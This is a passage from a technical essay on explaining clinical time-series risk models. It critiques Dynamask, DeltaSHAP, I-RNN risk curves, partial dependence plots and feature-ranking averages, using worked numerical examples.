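Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced, looks for a small set of cells that is enough to reproduce the prediction. It gives each cell a number $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the real value with a replacement:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}.$$

The cell keeps its value at m = 1, and μ replaces it at m = 0. μ is an average of the same feature at nearby hours, either on both sides or only up to the current hour. A third option blurs the series more strongly as m gets smaller. The software adjusts all the m's by gradient descent to keep two penalties low. One grows as the prediction on the mixed table moves away from the original prediction. The other pushes a chosen fraction of the m's towards 1 and the rest towards 0.

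A mask value of 0.9 is therefore not in units of risk, and it doesn't show whether the cell raised or lowered the predicted risk. It also depends on which other cells the mask keeps, because if two cells carry the same information, the mask may need only one of them. The user chooses what fraction of cells to keep, so a display with a tenth of its cells highlighted may only reflect a setting of 10%.

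In the difference model, suppose lactate was also 2 at 8:00 and each replacement is the average of the current and previous values. Replacing the 9:00 cell changes nothing, while replacing the 10:00 cell turns 4 into 3 and halves the output, so the best mask keeps 10:00 and drops 9:00. Even an average "up to the current hour" includes the current value, so a removed measurement still affects its own replacement.

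The problem is more serious when lactate has been 6 for the whole window. The average is also 6, so replacing the values with it changes nothing, and the mask can drop every lactate cell without affecting the prediction, even if lactate is why the risk is 70%. Dynamask with this kind of replacement is better suited to finding changes within the window than to explaining a risk level. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) uses the method with a simple moving average on hospital data, where forward filling makes long flat stretches common.

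### DeltaSHAP

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, return to signed contributions. Their method explains the effect of the latest measurements,

$$\Delta = f(\text{window}) - f(\text{window without the measurements at time } T),$$

by dividing Δ among them with Shapley values, which the software estimates from 25 random orders. Features not yet added keep their last earlier value, because the hospital's own preprocessing would have filled the gap in the same way. A final step rescales the contributions so that they sum to Δ, although the changes along each order already do.

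For lactate in the difference model at 10:00, Δ is 2 and the contribution is +2. This can differ from the change in risk since the last prediction. If lactate was 1 at 8:00, the output was 1 at 9:00 and 2 at 10:00, a rise of only 1. Without a new result at 10:00, the output would have fallen to 0, so the new result raised it by 2. DeltaSHAP estimates the effect of new measurements and leaves out changes caused by time passing or old data dropping out of the window.

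The researchers tested it on two tasks, both with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. One was predicting deterioration within 24 hours on MIMIC-III, with 2.5 million predictions from about 41,000 stays. The other was predicting sepsis within 12 hours on the PhysioNet 2019 data. Their main measure removes up to a quarter of the latest measurements, from the highest-ranked down, and adds up the absolute changes in the prediction:

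$$\mathrm{CPD}(K) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl|f(X_k)-f(X_{k+1})\bigr|,$$

where $X_k$ is the input after k removals. Adding absolute changes one at a time prevents cancellation between features that raise and lower the risk. AUPD is the average of CPD over all cut-offs up to K, which rewards putting the most influential features first. AUPP is the same calculation for the lowest-ranked features, where a small number is better.

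| Method | AUPD, MIMIC-III | AUPP, MIMIC-III | AUPD, PhysioNet 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaSHAP | 22.59 | 3.04 | 3.68 |
| DeepLIFT | 13.95 | 14.35 | 2.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.46 | 14.51 | 2.28 |
| Occlusion with values from the training data | 13.08 | 15.14 | 3.27 |
| FIT | 12.60 | 16.16 | 2.15 |
| WinIT | 10.06 | 16.56 | 1.27 |

DeepLIFT is a method related to integrated gradients. The 62% improvement in the paper's abstract compares a score of 22.59 with one of 13.95. Kim and colleagues multiplied all scores by 10,000, so the actual changes in predicted probability are 0.23 and 0.14 percentage points. On sepsis, DeltaSHAP's lead over the next best method is 13%. DeltaSHAP was also fast, but it did not come first on every measure. For example, removing the inputs FIT ranked highest lowered the MIMIC-III model's AUROC slightly more than removing those DeltaSHAP ranked highest.

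I don't think the table shows that DeltaSHAP is 62% more faithful, because the test replaces removed measurements by forward filling, which is also the reference DeltaSHAP uses to compute its contributions. Most of the other methods use zeros or generated values. With zero as its reference, DeltaSHAP's AUPD on MIMIC-III fell from 22.59 to 8.49, below every other method in the table. Forward filling is a sensible choice for a model that receives forward-filled data, and DeltaSHAP is probably the best of these methods for measuring how the latest results changed the prediction. The other methods' contributions may be faithful answers to different questions. The paper's patient examples, such as a large contribution when oxygen saturation dropped from 92% to 60%, are evidence only that DeltaSHAP's contributions are plausible.

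DeltaSHAP can miss delayed effects, as the researchers acknowledge. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, explains the full change between two predictions, including the effects of older data. If a method is complete, has a fixed reference, and explains a difference between two outputs as the difference between their explanations, one can subtract the earlier contributions from the later ones. This works for SHAP and integrated gradients, but not for Dynamask, which has to fit a separate mask each time. With subtraction, the change has three parts: the contributions of new cells, the changes in the contributions of cells in both windows, and the lost contributions of cells that have dropped out.

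Between 10:00 and 11:00, the difference model's output fell from 2 to 0 when forward filling repeated the 4. With a reference of 0, the new 11:00 cell contributes +4. The 10:00 cell's contribution goes from +4 to −4, a change of −8, and dropping the 9:00 cell removes a contribution of −2, which adds 2. The total is −2, which matches the fall in output. But the 11:00 cell still gets +4, even though nothing was measured then. Kim and colleagues use invented scenarios to illustrate that explaining changes has the advantage of putting less emphasis on filled values. This example shows that subtraction alone does not guarantee that advantage.

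### Do scores have to become graphs?

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July of that year, has a more general objection to scoring cells. A patient's lactate at 9:00 helps predict the lactate at 10:00. A method might therefore credit the 9:00 cell with an effect on the prediction that the model takes entirely from the 10:00 cell. The paper concerns forecasting models and global scores, which summarise a cell's importance over a whole dataset, and it tests eleven methods on three models with two inputs:

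$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the data follow $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \text{noise}$. For $f_3$ there is no noise, so $x_2 - \delta x_1$ is always 0 and $f_3$ always gives the same output as $f_1$. According to the paper, $x_1$ should score 0 under $f_1$ and $f_3$ and above 0 under $f_2$.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ under $f_1$ | Under $f_2$ | Under $f_3$ |
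|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, temporal version | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP is SHAP's general sampling method, TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt Shapley values to sequences, and TS-MULE perturbs segments of a series. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. All the SHAP and gradient methods fail on $f_3$, and ShapTime and TS-MULE also fail on $f_1$. FIT and WinIT miss the real effect in $f_2$. Dynamask passes on all three functions, but only because the paper counts its value of 0.01 as a detection, although it counts the same value from TS-MULE on $f_1$ as an error.

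The paper proposes to judge explanations by a graph instead. The graph has an arrow from an input cell to a forecast if the two remain statistically dependent once all other inputs and forecasts are known. An explanation is "DAG-faithful" (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph) if the arrows it implies encode the same dependencies. Models that agree on all realistic data must therefore get the same explanation, and an input must score 0 if it adds nothing given the others.

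The concern about borrowed credit is justified for some methods. If v(S) is the expected prediction given the known cells, as in Lundberg and Lee's definition, knowing $x_1$ alone shifts the expectation under $f_1$, and $x_1$ gets a Shapley value of $\tfrac12\beta\delta x_1$ (for inputs with mean 0). The paper's theorem also covers the "marginal" version, which fills in missing cells independently of the known ones, but in that version $x_1$ can never change the output of $f_1$, so its Shapley value is exactly 0. The paper's own KernelSHAP result is also 0.00.

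According to the abstract, having a single number per cell is not the main problem, but a later section describes the failure as "representational" and attributes it to exactly that. The proposed replacement is a three-dimensional table with an entry for each input feature, target feature and time. The entries represent only links from inputs to forecasts, not links between inputs. A clinical model that outputs a single risk has only one target, so its table would again contain one number per feature per hour.

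A score of direct influence does not have to describe relations between features. A contribution of +0.80 for lactate at 10:00 is a complete claim about the model, even though it leaves out the fact that patients' lactate at 9:00 predicts their lactate at 10:00. Relations matter when the effect of one input depends on another, as with the falling blood pressure and rising heart rate in the first section, but the proposed table has no entry for a pair of inputs acting together either. The graph is also derived from whichever entries are large enough, regardless of sign, so an explanation that reversed every red and blue cell could pass.

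For $f_3$, the methods with a nonzero score are arguably right. If β, γ and δ are all 1, then $f_1 = x_2$ and $f_3 = x_2 + (x_2 - x_1)$, which is $f_1$ plus the difference model. At a hospital where forward filling always copies the first lactate into the second cell, the two models agree on every patient. At a hospital that tests hourly, a patient with results of 2 and then 4 gets a prediction of 4 from $f_1$ and 6 from $f_3$. Someone who only wants to describe predictions at the first hospital can treat the models as the same, but someone deciding whether to use $f_3$ elsewhere needs to know that it uses $x_1$.

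When $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, it adds nothing once $x_1$ is known, so the paper's definition removes its arrow as well as $x_1$'s, although the paper still draws the arrow for $x_2$. If a laboratory reports lactate every eight hours and forward filling repeats each result, the definition removes the arrows from all eight copies, even if lactate is the only input the model uses.

For real data, the paper suggests a simpler check that needs no graph. If an explanation marks an input as having no direct influence, changing that input while holding the rest fixed should leave the forecast unchanged. This matches the definition of use in the previous section. Under $f_3$, however, raising $x_1$ by 1 with $x_2$ fixed changes the output by −γδ, so an explanation that met the paper's graph criterion would fail this check.

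## Univariate risk curves from an additive recurrent network

FIT, Dynamask, DeltaSHAP and the other methods in the previous section explain networks that may mix their features in any way. In *Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, Rahman, Chang and Rubin (2021) instead built the Interpretable-RNN (I-RNN), which keeps its features separate so that each contribution is a term in the model's own output. To describe the whole model, they used univariate risk curves, which plot one feature's value against its contribution to the log-odds across a group of patients. A clinician can judge a curve for systolic pressure in a few seconds. But each point averages many contributions, so the curve can misrepresent the network even if every contribution is exact.

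### One channel per feature

The I-RNN is a modified gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of recurrent network. In an ordinary GRU, every number in the internal state depends on all the inputs and on the whole previous state. The I-RNN has exactly one state number per feature, and its weight matrices are diagonal, which means that every weight linking two different features is zero. For a single feature with standardised value $x_t$, the update is

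$$r_t = \sigma(w_r x_t + v_r \hat h_{t-1} + b_r), \qquad z_t = \sigma(w_z x_t + v_z \hat h_{t-1} + b_z),$$

$$n_t = \tanh(w_n x_t + v_n r_t \hat h_{t-1} + b_n), \qquad h_t = (1-z_t)\,\hat h_{t-1} + z_t\, n_t.$$

Here σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to between −1 and 1. The candidate new state is $n_t$, and $z_t$ sets how far the state moves towards it. The old state $\hat h_{t-1}$ enters all four equations, so the feature's past affects its present contribution.

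Old measurements then lose influence. If $\delta_t$ is the time since the feature's last measurement, the state moves towards a baseline $\mu_t$ at a rate $\gamma_t$:

$$\hat h_t = \mu_t + (h_t - \mu_t)\,e^{-\gamma_t}, \qquad \gamma_t = \max(0,\; w_\gamma \delta_t + b_\gamma).$$

The baseline is either 0 or a linear function of the inputs. In the trained model, heart rate decays quickly, so old readings count for little, while the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure) decays slowly. The log-odds are a weighted sum of the decayed states of all D features plus a constant, called the output bias:

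$$y_t = \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_o^d\, \hat h_t^d + b_o.$$

If the state for lactate is 0.8 just after a test and the output weight is 1.5, lactate adds 1.2 to the log-odds. If the state then decays exponentially toward a baseline of 0 at a rate of 0.5, lactate adds only 0.73 one time unit later.

This design fixes some properties of the curves before training. With a baseline and starting state of 0, the state stays between −1 and 1, so a feature can never add or subtract more than its output weight. Rahman and colleagues also clip every input at four standard deviations from the mean. A lactate curve that levels off at high values is therefore faithful to the network, but clinicians shouldn't take it as evidence that the danger levels off.

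### From contributions to a curve

Rahman and colleagues define the contribution of feature d at time t, and its average over a patient's T time steps, as

$$c_t^d = w_o^d\,\hat h_t^d + b_o, \qquad u^d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t^d.$$

They plot $u^d$ against the feature's value for every patient and draw a smooth curve through the points with LOWESS, or locally weighted regression. To find the curve's height at a systolic pressure of 90, LOWESS fits a straight line to the points around 90, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and takes that line's value at 90. It repeats this at 91, 92 and so on. The published plots show the curve over histograms of the feature in stable and unstable patients. They also use the contributions to rank the features.

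### Accuracy and the evidence for the curves

The main task was to predict whether an intensive-care patient would soon need a haemodynamic intervention, such as drugs that raise blood pressure, large volumes of fluid or a blood transfusion. Rahman and colleagues, who work at Philips, started from a version of eICU much larger than the public one, with 3.3 million patient encounters. After filtering for hospitals with reliable records, they had 32,896 unstable events and 183,420 stable ones, each with six hours of data. They also predicted in-hospital death using PhysioNet 2012.

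| Model | AUROC, interventions (eICU) | AUROC, death (PhysioNet 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| I-RNN | 0.862 | 0.846 |
| GRU-Simple | 0.862 | 0.855 |
| GRU-D | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| RITS | 0.858 | 0.843 |
| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| GRU-Forward | 0.835 | 0.845 |
| Logistic regression | 0.797 | 0.834 |

GRU-Forward is an ordinary GRU that receives forward-filled values, and GRU-Simple also receives the elapsed times and a mask showing which values were actually measured. GRU-D learns decay rates, and RITS learns to fill in missing values. XGBoost (boosted decision trees) and logistic regression receive summaries of each feature, such as its minimum, maximum and last value.

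On the intervention task, the I-RNN matched the best networks without letting features interact. Rahman and colleagues conclude that their results refute the "myth" of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This conclusion is too strong, because they limited the other networks to one state number per feature. A GRU can normally have more, and a larger one might have done better. On PhysioNet they saw no difference between the models, and they suspect that recurrent networks are not useful for that task.

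The evidence for the curves is mostly that they match clinical expectations. Risk rises with high heart rate, high lactate, low systolic pressure and low haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells), and with temperatures that are too low or too high. The histograms behind the curves show similar patterns, and the feature ranking resembles one from XGBoost. This makes the curves plausible, but they could look much the same if the network relied on stand-ins for some of these features.

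Rahman and colleagues did examine the network's internals, by correlating every state number with every feature. In the I-RNN, each state correlated mainly with its own feature, while GRU-D's states correlated with many. Separate channels should produce this pattern, but correlation is a weak measure of separation. A state with a U-shaped response to temperature can depend entirely on temperature and still have a correlation near zero with it. Also, a state that depends only on haemoglobin will correlate strongly with haematocrit, because the two measurements move together.

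The paper reports no removal test or other experiment in which researchers change an input and compare the output with the curve. Single contributions need little testing in a fully diagonal I-RNN. For example, changing only the lactate cells changes only lactate's term, so the log-odds change by exactly the same amount. The curves do need testing, because they also depend on choices about the baseline, the inputs and the averaging.

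### When one feature's curve depends on another

Separating the features requires diagonal weights for the baseline and the decay rate as well as diagonal recurrent weights. The paper says that the baseline and decay weights "can also be constrained to be diagonal", but not whether they were in the model that produced the curves. Its plots show each feature's decay as a function of that feature's own elapsed time, which suggests that the decay weights were diagonal, but they give no similar evidence about the baseline weights.

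If the baseline weights are not diagonal, heart rate can change the contribution of lactate. Suppose the last lactate test was several hours ago, and the state is now 40% old value and 60% baseline. The old value is 0.5 and the output weight is 1. With an average heart rate, the baseline is 0, so lactate contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If a heart rate two standard deviations higher raises the baseline to 0.6, lactate contributes 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.56. A curve that attributes the extra 0.36 to lactate is unfaithful, because the lactate result has not changed. Anyone with access to the model can check for this by changing the heart rate and seeing whether lactate's contribution changes.

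The inputs can also reintroduce an interaction that the weights exclude. One feature, shock index, is the ratio of two others, heart rate and systolic pressure. If systolic pressure falls from 125 to 100, shock index rises from 0.48 to 0.60 in a patient with a heart rate of 60, and twice as much, from 0.96 to 1.20, in a patient with a heart rate of 120. So the effect of a falling pressure on the log-odds depends on heart rate, although the network is formally additive.

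The curve for systolic pressure leaves this out. It shows the effect of a fall in pressure while shock index stays the same, which requires heart rate to fall in proportion. A clinician who wants to know how much a drop in pressure raises the predicted risk has to add the changes in both channels' curves (three if mean pressure falls too). Each curve may be correct about its own input cells, but the label "systolic pressure" suggests that the curve covers everything the model does with that measurement.

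The output bias causes a simpler problem. The formula for $c_t^d$ adds $b_o$ to every feature's contribution, while the prediction includes it only once. The contributions at time t therefore sum to

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} c_t^d = y_t + (D-1)\,b_o.$$

The paper's ranking shows 21 features. With that many features and a bias of −0.1, the contributions of a patient at 50% risk (log-odds of 0) would sum to −2.0, which corresponds to a risk of 12%. The caption to the paper's patient example describes the risk score as the sum of the univariate risks, which is exact only if the bias is 0 or left out.

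The bias moves every curve up or down by the same amount, which changes where the curves cross zero. Readers naturally take that crossing as the point where a value turns from protective to harmful. With a bias of −0.1, a feature that adds 0.05 to the log-odds appears at −0.05. Plotting $w_o^d\hat h_t^d$ and stating the bias separately avoids this problem. Even then, zero refers to a state of 0, not to an average patient, so readers should compare two points on a curve before interpreting its height.

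### One curve for patients with different histories

Two patients have a systolic pressure of 90. One patient's pressure has been falling for hours, and the network gives it a contribution of 0.9. The other patient's pressure has been stable, and the network gives it a contribution of 0.3. The curve at 90 shows the average, 0.6, which is wrong by 0.3 for both patients. If all other terms put the log-odds at −1, the network predicts a risk of 48% for the first patient and 33% for the second, while the curve implies 40% for each.

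The I-RNN can distinguish falling from stable pressure because its equations include the previous state. A network that could not do this would have little advantage over a model that sees only the latest values. Rahman and colleagues attribute the better performance of recurrent networks on the intervention task to trends in blood pressure and heart rate. A curve of current values shows less of the network's behavior the more the network benefits from trends.

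Time since measurement has a similar effect. Patients with the same lactate result get different contributions depending on how old the result is, and the curve averages these too. Rahman and colleagues state that the I-RNN "does not utilize missingness information as a model input", since patterns of testing differ between hospitals. But the decay rate is calculated from the elapsed time, which depends on when staff chose to repeat the test. Adding elapsed times and the mask to an ordinary GRU raised its AUROC on the intervention task from 0.835 to 0.862, so timing is evidently quite informative for that task.

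Averaging over time makes the problem worse, because the paper does not specify whether a patient's average contribution is paired with the last feature value, the mean or something else. The choice matters a lot when values change. Suppose the patient whose pressure is falling has pressures of 130, 110 and 90 with contributions of 0, 0.3 and 0.9, while the stable patient has a pressure of 90 and a contribution of 0.3 at all three hours. Their average contributions are 0.4 and 0.3, respectively.

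| What is plotted | Falling patient | Stable patient | Curve at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last contribution against last value | 0.9 at 90 | 0.3 at 90 | 0.60 |
| Every hour's contribution against that hour's value | 0 at 130, 0.3 at 110, 0.9 at 90 | 0.3 at 90, three times | 0.45 |
| Average contribution against last value | 0.4 at 90 | 0.3 at 90 | 0.35 |
| Average contribution against mean value | 0.4 at 110 | 0.3 at 90 | 0.30 |

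In the last row, the curve rises from 0.30 at a pressure of 90 to 0.40 at 110, as if higher pressure were more dangerous, but the network never gave a higher pressure a larger contribution than a lower one. With thousands of patients the distortion would probably be milder, and the published systolic curve slopes in the right direction. The distortion could still do harm because Rahman and colleagues suggest that users correct a counterintuitive curve by flipping the sign of the output weight, which here would reverse a correct relationship.

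It is also unclear whether the early contributions should count at all. The researchers train the I-RNN by comparing only its final prediction with the outcome. That prediction includes only the final contributions, but the curve gives the earlier ones equal weight. Suppose that over six hours a feature's contribution is −2 five times and then +1. Its average is −1.5, even though the feature raised the only prediction the researchers checked in training. A trained network is unlikely to behave this way, but the training does not directly prevent it. If a ward uses the output every hour, the earlier contributions do matter, but then researchers need to test the earlier predictions as well. The simplest remedy for a model trained this way is to plot the feature's final contribution against its final value, with one point per patient.

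### Rebuilding the predictions from the curves

If the curves show what the model uses, they should be enough to reproduce its predictions. This can be tested directly:

1. Draw the curves $s_d$ from the training patients, with the output bias removed.
2. For each test patient, read off the height of every curve at the patient's latest value.
3. Add the heights and a constant a, chosen so that the average prediction on the training patients is right:

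$$\hat y_i = a + \sum_{d=1}^{D} s_d(x_{i,T,d}).$$

4. Compare $\hat y_i$ with the log-odds $y_i$ from the full network.

A suitable measure for the last step comes from Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, which describes software for approximating a model by a sum of simple functions. They call it the uninterpreted variation ratio:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

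U is 0 if the curves reproduce every prediction and 1 if they do no better than giving every patient the average $\bar y$. The example can be extended with two patients who have a systolic pressure of 130 and contributions of −0.2 and −0.4. If nothing else differs between the four patients, the curve gives 0.6 at 90 and −0.3 at 130. The squared errors sum to 0.20 and the total variation is 1.01, so U is about 0.20, which means the curve does not capture about a fifth of the variation in the network's predictions.

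The test patients must be different from those used to draw the curves. Asashiba and colleagues used functions of one and two features to approximate a small neural network trained on simulated data. U was 0.0012 on the training data and 0.0053 on new data, which is more than four times as high but still very low.

A high U could mean that the published curves are poor or that no curves could describe the network. To find out which, researchers can fit a second set of curves to the network's predictions by minimizing U, as the midr software does. Suppose the published curves have a U of 0.30. If the fitted curves have a U of 0.05, most of the loss comes from how the published curves were made, for example from averaging over time. If the fitted curves also have a U of 0.30, the network depends on something that current values do not show. In a fully diagonal I-RNN, that can only be the features'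 past values and the timing of the measurements.

The same comparison can be made for one feature at a time by checking its contributions against its curve, but small errors can add up across features. If 21 curves each have a typical error of 0.1, the typical error of their sum is about 0.46 when the errors are independent and 2.1 when they are all in the same direction. Errors in the same direction seem likely in a deteriorating patient, because blood pressure falls while heart rate and lactate rise.

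Scoring an explanation by the model one can build from it is not new. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) proposed testing additive explanations on new data as if they were models, by their fidelity to the original model's predictions and their accuracy on the real outcomes. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a related measure, interaction strength, which is the share of variance that one-feature effects cannot explain. Researchers have used it to choose among models for predicting wine quality. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned the output of several explanation methods into predictors and found only a small gap between these and the original model on its datasets. The test also exposes reversed signs. When the software read the wrong entry in one method's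 output, it inverted every local model, and the rebuilt predictor did worse than predicting the mean.

Measuring fidelity as well as accuracy is important for clinical models, because the rebuilt model can have the same AUROC as the network while giving many patients a different risk. This can happen if current values predict death about as well as whole histories do. That may be true of PhysioNet 2012, where even logistic regression on summary values came close to the I-RNN. The intervention task would be a harder test, because the recurrent networks gained more from the full series on that task.

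U can be low even when the curves are wrong for an important group of patients. Suppose the curves are wrong by 0.6 for the 5% of patients whose pressure is falling and exact for everyone else. If the log-odds have a variance of 1, U is only 0.018, even though the errors affect the patients for whom the model is most needed. Researchers should therefore report U separately for patients with changing values. The test also checks only the sum of the curves. Haemoglobin and haematocrit rise and fall together, so moving part of the slope from one curve to the other would hardly change U, although at least one of the two curves would then be wrong.

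### Partial dependence, individual curves and SHAP plots

Curves of this kind are much older than the I-RNN. A partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, works for any model. To find its height at a systolic pressure of 90, the software sets the pressure to 90 for every patient, leaves everything else alone, runs the model and averages the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v,\, x_{i,\text{other}}).$$

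The average can hide a strong effect completely. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 cases from

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbf{1}(X_3 \ge 0) + \text{noise},$$

where all three inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and trained a boosted-tree model on them. The slope for $X_2$ is +5 when $X_3$ is positive and −5 when it is negative. Half the cases have each slope, so the partial dependence plot is nearly flat and suggests that $X_2$ does not matter.

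Goldstein and colleagues solved this by plotting the curves before averaging them. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes with one feature, and the partial dependence plot is the average of these curves. If a model is additive, its ICE curves for a feature all have the same shape and differ only in height, so curves that are not parallel reveal an interaction. In the simulation, the ICE curves form a large X. Goldstein and colleagues also shift the curves to start from a common point, which makes differences in shape easier to see.

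SHAP dependence plots also keep the variation between patients, by showing one dot per patient, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In a model of 20-year mortality, Lundberg and colleagues found a wide vertical spread among people with a systolic pressure of 180, because high pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people. Replacing the dots with a smooth line through them would give almost the same kind of plot as the I-RNN's curves.

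For the exact formula in the simulation, without the noise, the plots at $X_2 = 0.8$ look like this (relative to $X_2 = 0$):

| Plot | Value at $X_2 = 0.8$ |
|---|---|
| ICE curves | +4 or −4, depending on $X_3$ |
| SHAP dependence plot | dots at +2 and −2 |
| Smoothed SHAP values | 0 |
| Partial dependence | 0 |

The SHAP dots are at half the height of the ICE curves because Shapley values divide the interaction equally between $X_2$ and $X_3$. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) use a framework that covers both kinds of plot to show that partial dependence gives a feature only its separate effect.

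The rebuild test would expose the problem with the flat curve. The one-feature curves capture only the small effect of $X_1$, so U is 0.998. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* proves that partial dependence is the best possible additive summary when the features are independent, as they are here, so choosing other curves would not help. Because even the best summary misses nearly everything, researchers need to report U along with the curves.

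For the I-RNN, whether pressure has been falling plays the role of $X_3$. ICE curves could show how much this matters. In a fully diagonal network, the other features cannot interact with systolic pressure, so curves for its latest value can differ in shape only because of the patients' earlier pressures and the measurement times. The vertical axis has to be in log-odds, because on the probability scale even an additive model has curves that aren't parallel.

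The partial dependence plot of an I-RNN can also differ from its risk curve when both are correct. Suppose 90% of patients had normal pressure until the last hour and the other 10% were already at 90. Setting everyone's latest reading to 90 gives the first group a sudden fall and a contribution of 0.9, while the second group keeps a contribution of 0.3. The average is 0.84. The risk curve uses only patients whose latest reading really is 90, and if half of them are stable, it shows 0.6. Partial dependence here describes a sudden change to 90 rather than the patients a doctor actually sees at that reading. If the software changed the whole series to 90 instead of only the last reading, partial dependence would be 0.3.

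Changing one input on its own also produces impossible patients, such as one whose systolic pressure rises to 150 while shock index and heart rate stay the same. *RHALE* (2023) points out that ICE curves share this weakness with partial dependence. Asashiba and colleagues trained 50 small networks on 200 simulated cases with two nearly identical inputs. The networks agreed closely where there were data, but their partial dependence curves diverged from the true function because the curves also averaged in predictions for input combinations that never occurred. Accumulated local effects, which add up the effects of small changes near real cases, came much closer to the true function, as did the curves from midr. The partial dependence curves are still faithful to the networks, but they partly reflect the networks' behaviour on inputs that a doctor will never see.

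These plots don't show time by default. Baniecki, Sobieski and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for time-to-event prediction in medicine and healthcare*, consider this a major limitation and define partial dependence and ICE curves separately for each time step t. Their models predict how the chance of an event develops over time from one fixed set of measurements, so t refers to the output. Plots for a risk model with hourly inputs also need to show when the measurement was taken. For the I-RNN, a simple improvement would be to draw one curve for patients with falling pressure and another for patients with stable pressure. In the four-patient example, this would reduce U from 0.20 to 0 if each pair has one patient with falling pressure and one with stable pressure.

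### Newer additive models: GATSM and TNAM

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, split each contribution into a part that depends only on the current value and a part that depends on time. Their model, GATSM, passes each value through a function $g_m$ for its feature, which is the same at every hour. It then combines the hours with attention weights, positive numbers that sum to 1 and set how much each hour counts. In a version with a single set of attention weights, the output at time t is

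$$y_t = \sum_{u=1}^{t} a_{t,u} \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, g_m(x_{u,m}).$$

The term $w_m g_m(x)$ is an exact univariate curve. It needs no averaging or smoothing, and two patients with a pressure of 90 always get the same value from it. However, its effect on the prediction is this value multiplied by the attention weight $a_{t,u}$, which depends on all features. If the curve gives 0.8 at a pressure of 90 and the weight for that hour is 0.5, the contribution is 0.40. If a different heart rate lowers the weight to 0.2, the contribution drops to 0.16 with the pressure unchanged. GATSM is therefore not an additive model in the sense used here. The full model can also use several sets of attention weights, each with its own output weights, so one feature can have several curves.

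The GATSM paper calls its model the first transparent one that can capture patterns over time, but it overlooks the I-RNN and does not compare the two. Its results suggest that history matters little on some clinical tasks. On PhysioNet data, GATSM reached an AUROC of 0.853 for mortality and 0.797 for sepsis. A neural additive model, which has a small network for each feature and used only the latest time step, reached 0.853 and 0.800. Removing GATSM's attention and time information also made little difference on these two datasets. For such tasks, a model that uses only current values may be the better choice, because its curves describe it exactly and the rebuild test would show no discrepancy. On NATOPS, a dataset of body movements, GATSM's accuracy was 0.956 and the additive model's was 0.242, so a model for that task needs the history.

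Huang, Tan and Sun (2026) put interactions back in with *TNAM*, which runs a separate recurrent network for each clinical variable and adds a module for interactions between pairs of variables. The module works on the frequencies in the variables' signals, such as slow trends and fast fluctuations. They report that TNAM outperformed existing methods at predicting death and early sepsis on five medical datasets. Univariate curves could describe at most the part of TNAM that treats each variable separately. With 21 features, there would also be 210 pairs to plot, and a plot of two current values would not be enough for any pair because the interactions involve whole signals.

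## Averaging contributions over time and patients

Few readers will study 21 risk curves, let alone 210 plots of feature pairs, so papers usually rank the features by an averaged contribution, a single number for each. Researchers use several formulas for this average, and these can rank the same features in opposite orders even when every contribution is exact.

### Three averages

Let $c_{i,t}^d$ be the contribution of feature d at time step t for patient i, who has $T_i$ time steps, and let N be the number of patients. The signed mean S, the mean of absolute values M and the I-RNN's ranking score R are

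$$S^d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} c_{i,t}^d, \qquad M^d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \bigl|c_{i,t}^d\bigr|, \qquad R^d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl|\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} c_{i,t}^d\Bigr|.$$

M is the usual choice for SHAP values. Rahman and colleagues use R, which averages over each patient's time steps before taking absolute values. R always lies between |S| and M.

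Suppose feature A is the blood pressure of a patient who arrives in shock and recovers after treatment. It contributes +0.8, +0.8, −0.8 and −0.8 over four hours. Feature B contributes +0.2 every hour.

| Average | Feature A | Feature B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean (S) | 0 | 0.2 | B |
| I-RNN's ranking (R) | 0 | 0.2 | B |
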